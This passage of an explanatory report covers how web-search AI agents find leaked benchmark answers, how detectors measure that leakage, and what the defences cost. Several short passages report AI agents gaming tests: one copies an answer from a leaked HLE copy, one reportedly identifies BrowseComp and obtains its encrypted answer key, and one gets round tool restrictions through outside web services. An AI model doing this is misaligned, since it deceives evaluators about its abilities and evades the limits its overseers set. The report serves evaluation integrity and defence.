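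*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for test items that models have memorized by giving each model the start of an item and checking how it continues. It then recalculates each model's score with no credit for the leaked items. This method can't detect answers that are on a web page but not in the model.

### Copies on Hugging Face

Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity in May and June 2025. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a page from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and the page's address contained the benchmark's name. This happened for about 3.4% of questions in HLE and 1.0% to 1.2% in SimpleQA. On GPQA, which each agent took four times, it happened in 1.9% to 4.2% of attempts. The paper's summary figure of about 3% therefore overstates the rate for SimpleQA.

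The official copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face require users to request access, but other people had uploaded open copies. In one published log, an agent compared its own answer with the one in an open copy of HLE, then gave the copy's answer.

The detector is crude. For HLE, it looks for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete", and it doesn't confirm that the page showed the agent the question it was trying to answer. It also checks only Hugging Face.

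On HLE, the agents did better on contaminated questions than on the rest, by over 10 percentage points for one agent and 20 for another. On GPQA they did no better. These comparisons could mislead because the contaminated questions may have been easier or harder to begin with, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran those questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is much better evidence that the copies had helped.

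The effect on the whole benchmark was small. Even a fall of 15 percentage points on 3.4% of HLE's questions would lower the total score by only about half a point. The researchers argue that small differences matter among leading models, and mention o3's 2.2-point lead over o4-mini, but half a point would not reverse that lead.

Hugging Face was probably not the only source of answers. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. Newer pages may have quoted the questions or just contained useful information. The date filter also relies on date information that some pages lack, so it may have let new pages through or hidden old ones.

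The rates may not apply to other agents. In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

### Three levels of leakage

A page can reveal less than the full answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of contamination in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (June 2026) and use a different detector for each.

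| Level | What the agent finds | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address suggests a benchmark or question bank | A list of patterns in web addresses |
| Question context | The question's text or source, without the answer | The longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question, divided by the question's length |
| Explicit answer | The question and its answer together | DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads the page |

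The address patterns are so broad that a page about blood tests could count as benchmark metadata. They match everything on the code-sharing site GitHub and any address containing a word such as "test" or "question".

The explicit-answer detector is stricter. It flags a case only when DeepSeek finds long passages of the question word for word, paired directly with the correct answer. When the researchers checked the cases it flagged in MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, about 95% were real leaks. They also hand-labelled 160 questions from another set, Medbullets, where the detector had no false positives and found 83% of the leaks. The 83% is based on at most 12 leaks, because the detector flagged only ten steps in all of Medbullets.

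The researchers then ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent, on six medical benchmarks. The leak rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Suspicious address | Explicit answer | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
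| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| HLE (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

MedMCQA, which takes its questions from Indian medical entrance exams, had by far the most explicit leaks. Exam-preparation sites often repost such questions, and some copies may be older than the benchmark.

### Are leaked questions as hard as the others?

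Wang and colleagues conclude that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4%. This matches the HLE results, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions without a suspicious address. The difference measures inflation only if the two groups of questions are equally hard, which the researchers assume.

Their other results cast doubt on this assumption. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 86.1% on questions where it came across a suspicious address and 90.2% on the rest. On MedQA, the figures were 88.0% and 92.8%. The same subtraction would imply that leakage lowered the MedMCQA score by 2.9 points. More likely, the agent searches for longer when a question is hard, which gives it more chances to come across a suspicious address.

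The 4% figure for HLE is also larger than the detected leaks can explain. The detector found explicit answers for only three of the 149 questions, so leaked answers could have raised the agent's score by at most 2.0 points, unless the detector missed some. The agent scored 8.4 points higher on HLE questions with a suspicious address, but the groups are so small that the 95% margin of error on that gap is about 14 points.

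MedMCQA may have had the largest inflation, although the subtraction suggests the opposite. The agent was right on about 95% of the questions whose answers leaked and 85% of the others. The leaks added about 2.4 points to its total score if it would otherwise have got 85% of the leaked questions right, or about 5.4 points if it would have got 72.5% right, which was its overall accuracy without search. These estimates still assume that the leaked questions were as hard as the rest, but they count only questions whose answers the agent found.

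The researchers also compared the agent's answers to the same question just before and just after each leak. On MedQA, accuracy rose from 8% to 90% after an explicit leak. Part of this increase is artificial, because an agent that had not yet proposed an answer counted as wrong.

A third analysis uses a method from medical statistics. It models the chance *h*(*t*) that the agent first reaches the correct answer at step *t* as

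*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₃*x*₃)

where *h*₀ is the chance without any leak, and each *x* changes from 0 to 1 once that level of leakage has occurred. An explicit answer multiplied the chance by between 2.2 and 8.9, depending on the benchmark. A suspicious address multiplied it by less than 1 on five of the six benchmarks. A web address can hardly make an agent worse at medicine, so this again suggests that suspicious addresses turn up more often on hard questions.

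Blocking the leaked pages and rerunning the same questions, as Han and colleagues did, measures score inflation more reliably than the leak rate alone. A high leak rate can occur with little inflation. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

### Source pages are meant to be online

For a web-derived item, the source page is online by design, so some question-context leakage is built in. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, an agent that searches curated sources, and found no leaks on 100 MedQA questions. The leak rate was much higher on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of biomedical papers, which Valyu can search. The paper gives that rate as 78% in one place and 65% in another.

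These figures don't show that the agent cheated, because finding the abstract is the task in a test of search skill. Han and colleagues' definition avoids confusing searching with cheating, because an abstract that existed before the benchmark does not derive from it.

The question-context detector may also miss the source page. One example is the question "How far had the northern pier of the Corvane Bridge sunk when engineers closed the bridge in 1958?" Its longest matches with the source passage, such as "the northern pier", are only three words long, or about a fifth of the question's length. A forum post that copied the question would score close to 1, so the detector is better at finding copies of a question than at finding its source.

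A builder who generates questions from web pages already knows each question's source URL. An auditor can use these URLs to exclude visits to the original sources, then examine any other page that contains a question's wording.

### A model that looked for the answer key

Encrypting the answers doesn't reliably keep them from an agent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, Anthropic reported in 2026 that the model had identified the test as BrowseComp and obtained the encrypted answers.

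Leaked answers had only a small effect on the scores when Anthropic used an improved check to look for them in its earlier results. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the check flagged 11 answers from a version that used several agents. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still answered eight correctly. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also flagged 11 answers, but the model got only five right the second time, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

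For the single-agent versions, Anthropic marked the newly flagged answers wrong without running the questions again. This takes less compute but probably makes the scores too low, since the models solved 13 of the 22 flagged questions in the reruns.

### The defences and their costs

| Defence | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked sites | Agents lose legitimate pages on those sites | Copies appear on other sites |
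| Private items | Outsiders can't check the items | The tests themselves expose the questions |
| Fixed document collection | Builders spend many hours assembling the evidence | Models memorise answers in training |
| Log inspection | Testers need full logs and pay for a model to read them | The detector misses a leak |
| New items | Builders have to repeat every check | The new items leak later |

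*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) filters the agent's queries, the search results and the pages it opens, blocking known hosts of benchmark data and any address that contains a benchmark's name. This is easy to add to an existing test, but it could block legitimate evidence, such as a GitHub page needed to answer a question about computer security.

A block list also has to cover indirect routes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, in tests, this later model could use outside web services to make requests that its own tools should have prevented. Anthropic now lets the model open only addresses that have already appeared in its search results or elsewhere in the conversation.

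Some benchmark builders add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark and exclude it from training data. Han and colleagues found that people who reposted HLE and GPQA had sometimes removed the string. The string also doesn't stop a search agent from finding the benchmark unless the search tool filters for it.

**Private items.** Keeping the questions and answers off the web prevents direct copying, but testing an agent on the live web sends parts of each question to search engines and other sites. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* points out that some commercial sites turn search queries into permanent public pages, so repeated tests can leave traces that later agents find. Answers can also leak through published logs. Pang and colleagues found agents retrieving earlier agents' solutions.

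In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 saved documents. They gave the model o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and had it look for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then checked the evidence and searched for whatever was missing, which took over 400 hours. This left 830 of the original 1,266 questions. To make the search harder, the researchers added pages that came up in searches for parts of each question but did not answer it.

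New web pages can't affect this benchmark, and every agent can use the same search tool. Scores still depend on which tool is used. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, which matches words, and 70.1% with a tool that matches meaning. GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% when it received all the evidence directly, so most of the difficulty is in finding the documents.

A fixed document collection does not stop leakage into training data. GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions without any documents, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have been trained on BrowseComp. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) later moved 80 of the questions, some of them reworded, to a collection of 553 million documents. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 52.5% of these questions without search and 85.0% with it.

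The collection also must not contain copies of the benchmark. One of the collections in *CORE* (2026) is a copy of Wikipedia from November 2023, which can't contain leaked BrowseComp answers because the benchmark came out in 2025. Before using a newer collection, a builder should search it for the text of each question.

Pang and colleagues search agents' logs for suspicious web addresses and queries, then have a model check whether the page closely matches the question. Wang and colleagues paid $221 for DeepSeek's judgements, compared with $384 to run their main agent. Many commercial agents give only a summary and a list of addresses, so outsiders can't inspect their logs in the same way.

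A sensible minimum for a benchmark that uses the live web is to block known copies of the benchmark, inspect every log, and rerun flagged questions with the leaking pages blocked. A fixed collection of documents is better for comparing agents over several years, provided that each model is also tested without access to the documents.

### When new items are comparable with old ones

Replacing the questions with newly generated ones makes online copies of the old ones irrelevant, at least for a while. Generating questions takes little work, but human review takes as much work each time. It also helps to use recent facts, as *LiveBrowseComp* does.

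Even frequent updates may not keep a benchmark's answers out of a model's training data. ArXivMath publishes new mathematics problems every month from recent papers. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on the June 2026 set but could not rule out that the model had trained on some of the source papers, because its training data also extends to June 2026.

Models tested on the same new set can be compared directly. Comparing their scores with scores on an older set is harder, because the new questions may be easier or have more wrong gold answers. To limit these differences, the builder should keep the same kinds of source, prompts, filter models, thresholds and review rules. A newer filter model would remove more questions and make the set harder, even if nothing else changed.

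Sets built by the same procedure may still differ in difficulty, so the builder should also run several reference models on both sets, with the same search tool and budget. Suppose they average 50% on the old set and 44% on the new one. Under the item response formula used for LiveRAG, with *a* = 1 and each set treated as a single question of average difficulty, a model that scores 60% on the new set would score about 66% on the old one. A model that scores 95% would score about 96%, so the builder shouldn't add six points to every score.

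This adjustment fails if leaked answers inflated the old scores. If leaks had added five points to the reference models' old average, the true difference between the sets would be one point, not six. The builder should block leaks when testing on the old set and choose reference models that have not trained on it.

A benchmark's builder can also keep some items private and include them in every version. If a model's score on the private items stays the same but its total score falls, the new public items are probably harder. The private items have to resemble the public ones, and the builder has to replace any that leak.

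Small sets make all these comparisons uncertain. The June 2026 ArXivMath set had 49 problems, so a score of 91% has a margin of error of up to about 8 points.

A new version of a benchmark should also state how many questions changed. *CMASS* contains 423 questions from four older benchmarks, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues list 243 as unchanged. They reworded 42, removed a condition from 23, narrowed 92 and changed the answers to 23. Only scores on the unchanged questions can be compared directly with scores on the originals, and even these may differ because the agents search a different collection.
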